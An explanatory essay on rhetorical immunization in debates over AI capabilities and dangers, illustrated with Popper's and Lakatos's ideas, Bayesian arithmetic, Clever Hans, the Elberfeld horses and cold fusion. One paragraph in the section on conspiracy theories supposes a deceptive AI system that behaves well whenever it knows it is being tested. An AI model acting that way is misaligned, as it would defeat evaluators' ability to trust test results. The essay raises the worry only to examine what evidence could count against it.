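# Rhetorical Immunization in Debates over AI Capabilities and Dangers

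## What makes a claim immune to refutation

Rhetorical immunization is the practice of arguing for a claim in a way that prevents any evidence from counting against it. Philosophers of science have written about the practice since the 1930s, mostly with psychoanalysis, Marxism and astrology in mind. In debates over AI, the claim may concern what a system can do or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and the accusation is now made both by people who think the technology is overrated, against its promoters, and by people who think fear of it is silly, against those who fear it. The accusation is usually aimed at an *immunizing move*, a particular argument or change of terms that protects the claim from evidence without making it better supported.

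An invented conversation shows how easy such moves are. Ana tells Ben that a new AI system can do a junior accountant's job. Ben tries it on last year's invoices, and it records a third of them incorrectly. Ana replies that Ben wrote poor instructions. She rewrites them, and the errors remain. She then says that Ben has the spring version and the autumn version is far better. Ben buys the autumn version, which makes the same mistakes. Ana then mentions an unreleased version and says that people who have seen it have no doubts. When Ben asks to see it too, she replies that by "do the job" she only ever meant "help someone do the job", and that Ben, as an accountant, would naturally prefer to think the system useless.

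Any of these replies could be true. Instructions matter, newer versions are often better, and accountants do have a stake in the answer. But each reply also removes one result that could have shown Ana wrong, and by the end none is left. Ben could have protected his claim in the same way. If the system had booked every invoice correctly, he could have said that its training data must have included similar invoices. If it had then passed a test with new ones, he could have said that real accounting is a matter of judgement and has little to do with invoices.

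### Popper's rules against rescue

Most later writing on the subject descends from Karl Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts how he developed his view by comparing theories he met as a young man. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that heavy bodies deflect light, which the physics of the day made very improbable, and a contrary result in Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 would have counted against the whole theory. But Popper could conceive of no human behaviour that would contradict the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler. He considered this their main defect, because a theory that fits every possible outcome predicts none of them, though their admirers considered it a strength. Marxism seemed to him to have failed differently. It had made real predictions, but when they did not come true, Marxists added assumptions until the theory fitted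 what had happened. Popper proposed that people agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory.

In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper counts a theory as falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation. A theory gains content by ruling things out, and it carries no information about the observations it permits. Ana's final claim, that the system can help someone do accounts, rules out next to nothing, because even a pocket calculator meets it. In principle, one genuine counter-example is enough to refute a universal law, but instruments break and observers make mistakes, so Popper would call a theory refuted only when somebody had found a contrary effect that others could reproduce.

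Popper also imagined an opponent, a "conventionalist", who could make any theory agree with the facts in four ways. The conventionalist can add an auxiliary hypothesis (an extra assumption made to save the theory), change the definitions of the terms, doubt the competence or honesty of the experimenter, or, as a last resort, doubt the acumen of the theorist who sees a conflict. Popper conceded that all four are logically permissible. He quoted the chemist Joseph Black's remark that "a nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena", and agreed with Black that such adaptation teaches us nothing.

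Popper proposed that people who want to learn from experience decide not to save their theories by these stratagems, and adopt a rule against each. An auxiliary hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the theory as a whole easier to refute. Anyone who changes a definition must treat the result as a new theory and examine it from the start, and nobody may change how a word is used without saying so. Anyone who rejects an experiment that others can check must provide a counter-experiment. A promise that somebody will one day derive the right answer from the theory does not count in the theory's favor. Popper allowed exceptions. He saw no harm in dismissing a single unrepeatable measurement as an error, and he thought physicists were sometimes quite right to distrust people who report occult phenomena.

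If immunity comes from the way people handle a claim, nobody can find it by inspecting the sentence. "This system can do a junior accountant's job" was testable, and Ben tested it, but what Ana did afterwards made it untestable.

### Why some rescues are good science

Popper's rules are hard to apply because an experiment never tests one statement at a time, as the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out. A prediction follows from the main hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions about instruments, conditions and background theory. In Ana's case, the main hypothesis is her claim (H), and the auxiliary assumptions are that the instructions were clear (A) and that Ben's answer key was right (B). If H, A and B together imply that the system's entries will match the key, a mismatch shows only that at least one of the three is false. Ana could therefore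 reasonably suspect A, at least the first time.

Scientists often add an assumption to save a theory from a failed prediction, and sometimes the assumption proves correct. Maarten Boudry's doctoral thesis on pseudoscience, *Here be Dragons* (2011), takes its examples from astronomy. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and astronomers then found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan. They soon dropped the idea, mainly because nobody could explain why observers on Earth couldn't see the planet. Both proposals were respectable when astronomers made them, even though they served to save a theory in trouble. But if Vulcan's defenders had gone on to claim that it was a kind of planet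 no telescope could detect, that would have been an *ad hoc rescue*, an assumption that is added only to explain away a failed prediction and yields no new prediction of its own.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher whom Popper taught, built this into a general account. He thought we should judge a research programme, a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims inside a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions. Scientists can legitimately adjust the belt to protect the core. A programme is progressive while these adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating when they only accommodate the latest failure. On this view, no single result can refute a programme.

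The account's weakness is that it does not say when a reasonable person must give up a claim. Boudry admits that many historical disputes had no clear point of collapse, and that scientists often recognised the decisive experiment only in retrospect. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that an assumption nobody can test today may become testable later. Popper's own example of a bad rescue was the proposal by George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz that moving bodies contract. He thought it had no refutable consequences, and philosophers have disagreed about the example ever since. A verdict of "degenerating" therefore has to come in degrees, and it should rest more on a run of adjustments than on a single one.

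### Excuses from outside, defences from inside

Boudry and the philosopher Johan Braeckman developed a classification that starts from a distinction Popper did not draw. An *immunizing strategy* is an argument that someone brings in from outside to protect a set of beliefs, while an *epistemic defence mechanism* is a structural feature of the beliefs themselves that protects them. Ana's excuse is a strategy, because the claim that an AI system can do accounts does not imply that Ben writes bad instructions. If she had held from the start that only people with a gift for it can draw out these systems' abilities, she would have a defence mechanism, because her theory would imply that every failure was the user's fault.

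The two authors found the same five patterns in widely different fields.

| Type | How it blocks refutation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation and moving targets | The speaker chooses words with a bold and a weak reading and switches when trouble comes | When Christ did not visibly return in 1873–74, Jehovah's Witnesses held that he had come as an invisible spirit |
| Postdiction and feedback loops | Believers infer a hidden cause only from the outcome that it should explain | If a healing ritual fails, someone must have performed it wrongly |
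| Conspiracy thinking | Believers treat contrary evidence as the conspirators' work | A writer on alien abduction blames the thin evidence on the aliens' secrecy |
| Changing the rules of play | The speaker rejects the standard of proof itself | Healers argue that every patient is unique, so that no trial can compare groups |
| Invisible escape clauses | After a failure, the speaker adds a factor that is very hard to check | An astrologer whose forecast from the birth date fails appeals to the stars at conception |

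The line between strategy and mechanism can shift. An excuse that defenders invent in an emergency can become doctrine after enough use, and it is then hard to tell what belongs to the theory and what its defenders added. A strategy also need not be planned. Boudry thinks that beliefs with such defences may survive better than beliefs without them, so a person can hold a well-protected view in complete sincerity. Calling a move immunizing therefore describes its effect on the evidence and does not accuse anyone of bad faith, although in AI debates it often sounds like an accusation.

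A common form of equivocation is the *motte-and-bailey*, in which a speaker advances a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one when the critic has left. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, writing about postmodernist philosophy, named it in 2005 after the medieval castle, where people want to live on the open land, the bailey, but can hardly defend it, so they withdraw to a stone tower, the motte, when attacked. André Kukla, another philosopher, noticed that repeating the cycle lets someone "maintain an indefensible position forever". Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who helped to make the term popular, illustrates it with the sentence "reality is socially constructed". On the modest reading, people perceive the world through the categories of their society, so that one person may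 see as blue a shade that another sees as green. Hardly anyone disputes that. On the bold reading, society produces the facts themselves, which observations about colour words do not support.

The charge is easy to misuse. Large camps contain people who hold the bold view and people who hold the modest one, and a critic who quotes them side by side can make it look as if somebody retreated when nobody did. Shackel thinks a critic may still fault the shared doctrine, as long as they don't accuse an individual of switching. Some people also want only the modest claim accepted, and a fair test is to grant it and see what they do next. If Ben agrees that the system can help accountants and Ana is content, there was no bailey. If she goes on to advise firms to stop hiring juniors, her advice still depends on the bold claim she has stopped defending.

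Ana's parting remark, that an accountant would naturally say so, belongs to another family, *psychologizing*, which means explaining why someone holds a view, by fear, denial, vanity or money, instead of answering it. Boudry classes it as conspiracy thinking when the theory itself supplies the explanation, as when Freud attributed objections to psychoanalysis to the critics' own repressions. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian apologist, had named the general habit "Bulverism" in the 1940s, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver who discovers at the age of five that refuting people is unnecessary. The boy's father has been maintaining, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answers that he only says so because he is a man.

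Lewis argued that a critic must show that a belief is wrong before explaining why someone holds it. Suppose a man calculates that he has a large bank balance, and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend can find out only by checking the sums, not by studying the man's character. The man's wishes matter only if the sums are wrong, in which case they may explain the error. Lewis added that anyone can make accusations of motive, since there is always some motive for believing a thing and another for disbelieving it. Boudry takes a compatible view. He allows a critic to say that only the desire to save a theory explains some manoeuvre, provided that the critic has first looked for proper reasons and found none.

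### What an excuse does to the odds

Probability theory gives a way to measure what a claim loses through these moves. Suppose Ben gives Ana's claim a probability of 20% before any test, and gives the remaining 80% to the rival view that the system cannot do the job. The test is a batch of invoices with a pass mark. If Ana's claim is true, the system has a 90% chance of passing. If the rival view is true, it still has a 30% chance, because the batch may happen to be easy.

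The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a pass it is 0.9/0.3, or 3. For a failure it is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, tells Ben to multiply his odds by this ratio. He starts at odds of 1 to 4. A pass takes him to 3 to 4, which is 43%, and a failure takes him to 1 to 28, which is a little over 3%. Written out in probabilities:

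- after a pass: (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%
- after a failure: (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.02 / 0.58 ≈ 3%

Before the test, Ben expects a pass with probability 0.42 and a failure with probability 0.58. If he weights his confidence after each result by the probability of that result, the average is 0.18 + 0.02, the same 20% he began with. This is *conservation of expected evidence*. If one outcome would raise your confidence in a claim, the opposite outcome must lower it, and the possible gain and loss balance when weighted by their probabilities, so nobody can plan a test that is certain to leave them more confident.

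Suppose Ana now offers an excuse that makes failure as likely under her claim as under the rival, with probability 0.7. A pass then has probability 0.3 under both. Both likelihood ratios are 1, so Ben stays at 20% whatever happens. With the excuse in place, a pass no longer supports Ana's claim, just as a failure no longer counts against it. People who use such excuses seldom accept that a pass has stopped counting. They move to 43% when the system passes and use the excuse to stay at 20% when it fails. The average of those two results, weighted as before, is about 30%, so they could raise their confidence by half by scheduling a test, before seeing its result.

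The error becomes enormous over many tests. Suppose the rival is true and the system is tested on ten independent batches. On average it passes three of them by luck. Someone who counts the three passes and excuses the seven failures multiplies the odds by 3 three times and ends at 87%, while someone who counts all ten of the same results ends at about one chance in 120,000.

A good excuse can still tell Ben where to look next. Suppose he had thought in advance that, if the claim was true, there was a one in ten chance of a hidden fault in the set-up that would lower the system's pass rate to 0.3. After a failure, the probability of that fault, if the claim is true, rises from 10% to 70%. Yet the probability of the claim itself still falls to 3%, because the 0.9 already allowed for the fault. The excuse cannot return it to 20% until Ben has looked and found the fault.

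By the same arithmetic, motives do matter when Ben can't check the evidence himself. If Ana presents invoices and results that he can check, her interest in the company tells him nothing more. If she reports on the unreleased version and he has to take her word for it, he must consider how probable her report would be if the version were bad. For someone with shares in the company, it might be almost as probable as if the version were good, and the likelihood ratio of the report would then be close to 1. A *private demonstration*, evidence that only its presenters or people they choose can inspect or repeat, therefore makes character and money relevant to a dispute in a way that a public test would not.

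### Telling revision from immunization

People should change their claims when they learn something, and a critic who treats every change as a dodge is also making an immunizing move. A revision is more likely to be honest if the speaker announced it, if the revised claim leads to new predictions, and if the speaker became less confident.

Popper's ban on silent changes of usage requires people to announce when they change a claim. If Ana says, "I was wrong that it can do the job; I now think it can help", she has revised her view, and Ben may judge the new claim afresh. If she says she only ever meant that it can help, she keeps the credit for the bold claim without the risk of being proved wrong. People can also change a test silently. *Moving the goalposts* means replacing an agreed test with another after the first has been passed or failed, without admitting the change. The new test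 may well be better, since people often discover what was wrong with a test only when they see something pass it. If they say so openly, they are not moving the goalposts.

Lakatos asked for new predictions. "Your instructions were bad" can be an honest diagnosis if Ana adds that the error rate will drop from a third to under 5% with her own instructions, which gives Ben a new way to refute her. Boudry suggests also checking whether people still apply an assumption when results are good. An ad hoc assumption has no limits on its use, so it can explain away any failure, and its owner forgets it as soon as the results are good. An astrologer who blames a failed forecast on the unknown hour of conception does not mention conception after a success. Ana fails this test if she would have accepted good results from Ben's instructions without asking how he wrote them.

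A loss of confidence is harder to observe because it happens in someone's head, but people can report it. After the second failure, Ana might say that she had been 90% sure and is now 60% sure. A speaker who reports the same certainty after every failed prediction either never expected the predictions to come true or is not counting the failures. Here too, one case proves little, since people may rightly hold firm when the test was weak. As the figures above show, confidence should hardly move if the likelihood ratio of a failure is close to 1.

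None of the three questions can show on its own whether a claim is immune to refutation. Someone can openly announce a change to a claim and still end up with one that rules out nothing. And astronomers did nothing wrong when they supposed an unseen planet, Neptune, to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit.

### When a protected belief is reasonable, or true

Some philosophers think this complaint is overdone. Their test case is the conspiracy theory, which they think is hard to refute for a legitimate reason, since conspirators hide things. If a group has planted false evidence, we should expect to find evidence of its innocence. Brian Keeley, whom critics of conspiracy theories often cite, observed that investigators who held strictly to falsifiability might have given up on Watergate too early. Resistance to evidence is also not unique to cranks, because defenders of any theory can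 save it from a contrary result by adjusting an auxiliary assumption. These philosophers are called particularists because they want to judge each conspiracy theory on its own merits. Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, describes particularism as the dominant view in the field and opposes it.

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, opposes it on different grounds. She reserves the term "conspiracy theory" for a belief in a conspiracy that its holder has closed to all counter-evidence, and argues that such a belief is always irrational. Believers may expect some evidence to be planted, but that cannot justify dismissing all of it. The particularists answer that few actual believers are completely closed to counter-evidence. They can point to a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which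 an AI system responded with evidence to people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. These short conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that some resistance to contrary evidence is reasonable and that unlimited resistance is not. The likelihood ratio shows why. A theory that includes a cover-up makes exculpatory documents less surprising, so they should count less against it, but they should still count for something unless the theory makes them as probable as innocence would. Each extension of the plot, to another laboratory or newspaper, also lowers the theory's prior probability. The same reasoning applies to the worry that a deceptive AI system would behave well whenever it knew that somebody was testing it. The worry is coherent, and if it is right, good behaviour in tests is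 only weak evidence of safety. But anyone who holds it should still be able to name an observation, perhaps from a different kind of test, that would make it less likely.

An immunized claim may still be true. In the example, the excuse left Ben's estimate at 20%, where it started. It kept him from learning more but gave him no reason to lower the estimate. Showing that Ana argued badly shows only that her arguments don't support the claim. Ben can find out whether the system can keep his books only by testing it, after he and Ana have agreed on what each possible result would mean.

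## Clever Hans: the horse that seemed to calculate

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans appeared to do arithmetic, and the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found out how. Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was a retired mathematics teacher who believed that horses could learn to reason if they were taught like schoolchildren. He had spent four years teaching Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. In the dispute that followed, believers and sceptics both made immunizing moves, until Pfungst ran tests that could distinguish between their explanations.

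As Pfungst recounts in *Clever Hans* (1911), von Osten showed the horse daily around noon in a courtyard and never charged admission. Hans tapped his answers with his right forefoot, nodded for yes and shook his head for no. When asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine for the numerator and then ten for the denominator. He gave the factors of 28, told the time from a watch, spelled words by tapping the row and place of each letter on a chart, and indicated which note spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

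Von Osten blamed Hans's mistakes on the horse's character. He said that Hans was moody and stubborn, and that Hans lost respect for questioners who did not know the answer and teased them with wrong ones. In Boudry and Braeckman's terms, this was an epistemic defence mechanism, because it already implied that Hans would fail the most informative test, in which the questioner did not know the answer.

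Many sceptics were just as sure. They assumed that von Osten was a fraud who signalled to the horse with his slouch hat, his long coat, his eyes, or the hand he put into a pocket full of carrots. They had not tested any of these ideas. Schillings, a zoologist who had arrived as a doubter, got correct answers from the horse in von Osten's absence. He was usually bareheaded or wearing a cap, which counted against the hat theory. Some people then concluded that Schillings was a fraud too.

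### What the commission of September 1904 concluded

Thirteen men met on 11 and 12 September to look for tricks. They included the circus manager Paul Busch, the director of the Berlin zoo, a physiologist, and Carl Stumpf, who headed the university's Psychological Institute. One man watched von Osten's head, another his right hand, and so on, while Busch watched his behaviour as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. Their report unanimously ruled out intentional signs. It also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar" and recommended a serious investigation.

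Many people wrongly concluded that the commission had declared Hans able to think. Stumpf later explained that it had acted as a court of honour for two men accused of fraud, and that its wording left room for unintentional signs of an unfamiliar kind. Few newspaper readers could have guessed how much depended on the word "familiar". People assumed, though the commission never said so, that a horse that gets sums right must be either thinking or obeying a trickster.

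The commission had also run five trials that might have raised doubts about Hans's ability to calculate. Schillings gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who did not know the number, then came in and asked Hans to use it in a calculation. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. The trials were too poorly controlled to be conclusive, because Schillings had twice mistakenly told Hans to repeat the number, and Pfungst later suspected that people who were still thinking of the number had prompted the horse.

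### Questioners who did not know the answer

Pfungst worked with Stumpf and Erich von Hornbostel, who kept the records, from 13 October to 29 November 1904, mostly inside a canvas tent in the courtyard. He first befriended the horse, which soon answered him as readily as von Osten. His main tool was *blinding*, which means keeping the answer or condition from people in an experiment so that they cannot influence the result. For example, he held up a card so that only Hans could see the numeral, then repeated the trial with the questioner also seeing it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum.

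| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The public performances could not have shown whether Hans was calculating or reading signals. When the questioner knew the answer, Hans would probably have answered correctly just as often under either explanation. The likelihood ratio between the two was therefore close to 1, and more spectators would not have changed it.

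Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so tiredness or a bad mood could not easily explain the horse's errors. In one run with von Osten as questioner, Hans tapped 14 for a hidden 8, then 8 once von Osten had seen the card. He then tapped 8 for a hidden 4, and 4 once von Osten had seen it. His mood would have had to improve each time von Osten looked at a card. But the results did fit von Osten's claim that Hans teased ignorant questioners. They also fit telepathy, since a mind-reading horse would fail when the questioner didn't know the answer. To rule out these explanations, Pfungst had to find out how the answer reached the horse.

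### Finding the signal

He first tested whether Hans needed to see the questioner. Hans wore blinkers 15 centimetres square, and the questioner, who knew the answer, stood where the horse could hear but not see him, then stepped into view and asked again. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, but in only 2 of 35 (6%) when he could not. In another 11 trials, nobody could be sure whether Hans had seen the questioner, because he tore at his lines to get a look, which he had never done before. Popular accounts sometimes confuse these figures with the earlier ones. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for instance, gives 6% as the score when von Osten did not know the answer.

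Earlier trials with smaller blinkers were hard to interpret because it was often unclear whether Hans could see the questioner. He scored 24% in 25 trials when he could not see the questioner, 82% in 44 when he could, and 72% in 39 doubtful trials. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which raised the unseen score to about 53% and made it seem that Hans did not need to see the questioner. Pfungst got a clear result by using larger blinkers and keeping the doubtful trials separate.

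Hans failed when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner, even though the questioner knew every answer. The idea that he teased ignorant questioners does not explain these failures, and neither does telepathy, unless it requires a line of sight.

Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people bent their heads and trunks slightly forward to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they raised their heads with a tiny jerk, and he stopped. Some people objected that the questioner might have relaxed because the horse had stopped. So one observer timed the head with a stopwatch while another timed the hoof. When Pfungst was the questioner, the head moved first in at least 92% of the trials in every series. For Schillings the figure ranged from 74% to 100%. The results for von Osten, whose movements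 were the smallest, were much less consistent, and the hoof moved first in all of one observer's first eight timings. The timings improved with practice, but his results alone would not have convinced a doubter.

Deliberately controlling the signal gave far better evidence. Hans did not respond to any question while Pfungst stood upright, but he began tapping in 29 of 30 trials when Pfungst merely lowered his head. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20, and 26 trials of this kind gave similar results. In 70 trials at varying distances, most with von Osten as questioner, Hans responded accurately up to 3.5 metres away, was right only a third of the time between 4 and 4.5 metres, and was never right beyond that. Von Osten thought these trials were testing the horse's hearing, so he could not have adjusted his behaviour to suit the result.

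Hans's mistakes also fitted the explanation that he was following unintentional cues. Von Osten unknowingly turned his head and body towards the coloured cloth he wanted Hans to fetch from a row, and the horse followed that direction. In 73% of the 63 errors that Pfungst analysed, Hans chose a cloth right beside the correct one, whatever its colour.

### Pfungst plays the horse

In the laboratory, Pfungst tested whether ordinary people make such movements without noticing. A volunteer stood beside him and concentrated on a number, and Pfungst tapped with his right hand until he saw what he took to be the final movement. He tested 25 people, including children of five and six, and all but two made the same involuntary movements. None of them worked out what he was watching. He then asked 12 people to think of one of four or six ideas, such as "up", "left" or "no", and guessed which one by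 watching their heads and eyes. He was right in 73% of 350 trials, while blind guessing would have averaged at most 25%.

Pfungst also fastened levers to the heads of four men and recorded their movements on smoked paper. Their head jerks averaged one millimetre, and he guessed that von Osten's had been no more than a fifth of that. He reacted to the jerks in about three tenths of a second, roughly the reaction time he had estimated for the horse. Two of the men knew something of what he was looking for, which made them worse subjects. Pfungst's success rate with one of them fell from 73% in 90 trials to 20% in the next 20, as the man grew tense and stopped moving.

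These experiments explain why so many honest people had been wrong. Schillings had signalled to Hans for months without knowing it, and Pfungst had got right answers before he understood how. Busch knew the signals that trainers use on purpose and looked for those. Honesty and expertise could not help when the witnesses were unknowingly supplying the answers. Blinding works even if nobody knows what the signal is, so no number of good witnesses can replace it.

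Pfungst had also shown what it takes to prove a charge of hidden cueing. He identified the cue, showed that the horse's performance collapsed without it, and could produce any answer he liked by supplying it. The people who blamed the hat were right that Hans depended on signals, but they had done none of this. The same standard applies to anyone who makes the charge now, including those who call a language model a Clever Hans.

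### Von Osten's reply and the Elberfeld horses

When the first blinker tests failed, von Osten flew into a rage at the horse and told the researchers they must admit that he had had good reason for his belief. The next day he believed as firmly as ever. After Stumpf told him the results, he wrote to forbid further experiments, saying that their purpose had been to corroborate his theories. Pfungst thought him sincere and noted that he had turned down a vaudeville company's offer of at least 30,000 marks a month. Von Osten had observed part of the signal himself. He once told Hans to count to 7 and announced that he would straighten up at 5. In all five attempts, the horse stopped when he straightened, which he attributed to caprice.

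Some believers replied that Pfungst had retrained the horse to fit his theory, an explanation that the encyclopedia entry *Elberfeld Horses* still considers likely. Retraining would explain the results, but it does not fit the timing. Before Pfungst's main series began, Schillings had already stopped believing that Hans could think, after trials in which nobody present knew the answer. In December 1904, Stumpf pointed out that Hans was still answering von Osten as brilliantly as before.

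Von Osten died in 1909 and left Hans to Karl Krall, a rich jeweller from Elberfeld, whose story Vezzani (2013) tells in *The Elberfeld Horses*. Krall trained two stallions, Muhamed and Zarif, and later added Hänschen, a pony, and Berto, who was blind. He reported that Muhamed could add after 13 days and multiply after 20, and that the horses later extracted roots. Krall wrote that he needed his own horses to get a proof free of objections. Schröder, in *Die rechnenden Pferde*, answered that a man who sets out to prove what he already believes lacks scientific doubt.

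Krall's book of 1912 persuaded eminent people. Wilhelm Ostwald, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, compared its importance to that of Darwin's main work, and the biologist Ernst Haeckel called the experiments convincing. The psychologist Édouard Claparède wrote that the horses had answered under conditions that ruled out any signs. Twenty-four scientists signed a protest at the 1913 International Congress of Zoology in Monaco, which drew about 700 people according to The Spectator (1913). Dexler, who led the protest, complained that one critic, Professor Plate, called the protest improper but also asked for a proper investigation, as the protest had.

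Such an investigation needed questioners who did not know the answers and so could not cue the horses by sight, sound or touch. Vezzani reports that Krall refused all three of Pfungst's requests to study the horses, and that Krall's own trials with such questioners had largely failed, as he admitted in his book. Krall's supporters preferred to point to Berto, who was blind. Berto was a fair answer to the claim that all such horses must follow visible movements, but he could still have received cues through hearing or touch, and Krall gave him sums by drawing the figures on the horse's coat with a finger.

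When Claparède tested the horses in March 1913 without Krall, they got almost everything wrong, whether or not he knew the answers. Krall said that results depended on whether the horses liked the visitor. This ad hoc explanation was an old one, and Hans had already been a counterexample: he liked Pfungst well enough to answer him readily, but still failed when Pfungst did not know the answer. If Claparède had been giving the horses signals, they should have done better when he knew the answers, so his result fit better with somebody else giving them. Claparède gradually came to think that the horses were merely trained.

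Others proposed telepathy, which was hard to reconcile with a report by the writer Maurice Maeterlinck. He said that while alone with the horses, he set cards before them without looking, and they tapped the correct sums. If that was right, he did not know the answers, so the horses could not have read them from his mind.

A Danish conjurer, Faustinus Edelberg, found a more likely explanation in 1913. He deliberately put a mistake in a fourth-root problem and grew suspicious when Krall's groom, Albert, spotted it at once. Muhamed answered correctly only when he could perceive Albert, who could signal even from some distance outside the stable. The horse stopped tapping when Albert shook his head slightly, and once Faustinus knew this, he could make Muhamed give right or wrong answers as he pleased. This met Pfungst's standard, though this time the signal was intentional.

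Krall stopped the inquiry when he heard. The zoologist H. E. Ziegler found it surprising that anyone would believe a "conjurer and fortune-teller" over so many scientists. This was an attack on the experimenter, whereas Popper's rules called for a counter-experiment. Faustinus had weaker evidence about the other horses. Hänschen and Berto also failed when they could not perceive Albert, but Faustinus never discovered what signal they used, and he could not test Zarif at all. In 1915 the army took Albert, and Krall gave up the stable.

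## Cold fusion after the failed replications

Pfungst could make Clever Hans succeed or fail at will, but nobody in the cold fusion dispute could produce the claimed effect on demand, not even the two chemists who announced it. When a laboratory found nothing, defenders could always say it had missed some condition the effect required. Some of these replies were reasonable at first, and one included a testable prediction.

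### The announcement of 23 March 1989

Martin Fleischmann of the University of Southampton and Stanley Pons of the University of Utah told a press conference that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The current drove deuterium into an electrode of palladium, a metal that absorbs hydrogen. They said the setup gave off more heat than the current and any chemical reaction could supply, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing. AP's *Breakthrough Claimed in Nuclear Fusion* (1989) reported hopes of almost unlimited clean energy.

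Physicists found this implausible because nuclei repel each other and normally fuse only at millions of degrees. Palladium seemed unlikely to help, because deuterium atoms are farther apart in the metal than in deuterium gas. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), by an expert panel for the US Department of Energy, gives the distance as about 0.17 nanometres in the metal and 0.074 in the gas. Even in the gas, theory predicts only one fusion a year in a mass of deuterium equal to the sun's. To explain the reports, palladium would have had to raise that rate by a factor of at least 10<sup>40</sup>.

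Fusion also leaves products behind. Two deuterium nuclei form either helium-3 and a neutron or tritium and a proton, about equally often. A cell that produced one watt in this way would emit nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Fleischmann and Pons reported a billion times fewer neutrons than fusion would have emitted in producing the heat they reported. They had inferred those neutrons from a gamma-ray peak, which a group at MIT pointed out was narrower than their type of detector could record. The panel concluded that the peak was an artifact of the apparatus.

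To protect patent claims, university administrators held the press conference before the paper appeared (Axios, *The University of Utah claimed it achieved cold fusion 35 years ago*, 2024). The paper, Fleischmann and Pons's *Electrochemically Induced Nuclear Fusion of Deuterium* (1989), gave too few details for anyone to copy the experiment exactly. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026), a history sympathetic to the field, lists what was missing or unclear: how to prepare the palladium, load it with deuterium, calibrate the cell and run controls. Scientists tried anyway, working from newspaper stories and scraps of the manuscript they shared by telephone and fax, as Physics Today described in December 1989.

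### Thirteen groups without heat and five with it

The American Physical Society discussed the claim in Baltimore on 1 and 2 May. The society's *Cold Fusion, Pulsars, and Z Particles at the APS Baltimore Meeting* (1989) reports that nearly forty speakers offered very little support for it. By November, the federal panel had papers from five groups that had observed excess heat, including the Utah group, and thirteen that had not. Harwell, a British nuclear laboratory, ran 11 cells for up to 33 days, with 14 control cells. Caltech ran five cells and EG&G Idaho ran more than 20. Unpublished reports were more evenly split, with eleven groups seeing excess heat in some cells and thirteen seeing none.

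Experimenters can easily find excess heat by mistake. Part of the current splits the heavy water into gases, which carry energy away if they escape. To calculate the heat a cell should give off, the experimenter therefore subtracts about 1.53 watts per ampere from the input power. A cell running on one ampere at five volts takes in five watts and should give off 3.47 watts of heat. If a third of the gas recombines inside the cell unnoticed, it returns about half a watt, which looks like an excess of 10% of the input. Most groups with positive results reported excesses of between 2% and 30%. Closed cells avoid the problem by recombining all the gas, and most experimenters who used them found no excess.

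The panel found no convincing evidence of a nuclear process and recommended against special funding, though it favoured modest support for careful experiments. On its laboratory visits, it never saw a working cell that anyone claimed was producing excess heat at the time. It acknowledged that some groups had reported sudden bursts of heat too large to explain by calibration errors alone.

### The experimenters' regress

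Norman Ramsey, a physicist who co-chaired the panel, threatened to resign unless its report included a preamble he had drafted. In it, he conceded that advocates could discount any good experiment that found nothing as "merely not working for unknown reasons". The sociologist Harry Collins had described the same difficulty in *Changing Order* (1985), after studying physicists who disagreed about whether Joseph Weber had detected gravitational waves. They needed a good detector to find out whether there were waves to detect, but they had to know whether there were waves to judge whether a detector was good. Collins called this the *experimenters' regress*. He had also found that laboratories struggled to build a new type of laser from published descriptions alone, but everyone could see whether a laser worked.

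Scientists can break part of the circle by calibrating their instruments. They can check a calorimeter, which measures heat, with a heater of known power, and a neutron counter with a radioactive source. But neither check shows whether the palladium is in the right condition. To make their excuses testable, defenders had to name a condition that others could check without first looking for the heat.

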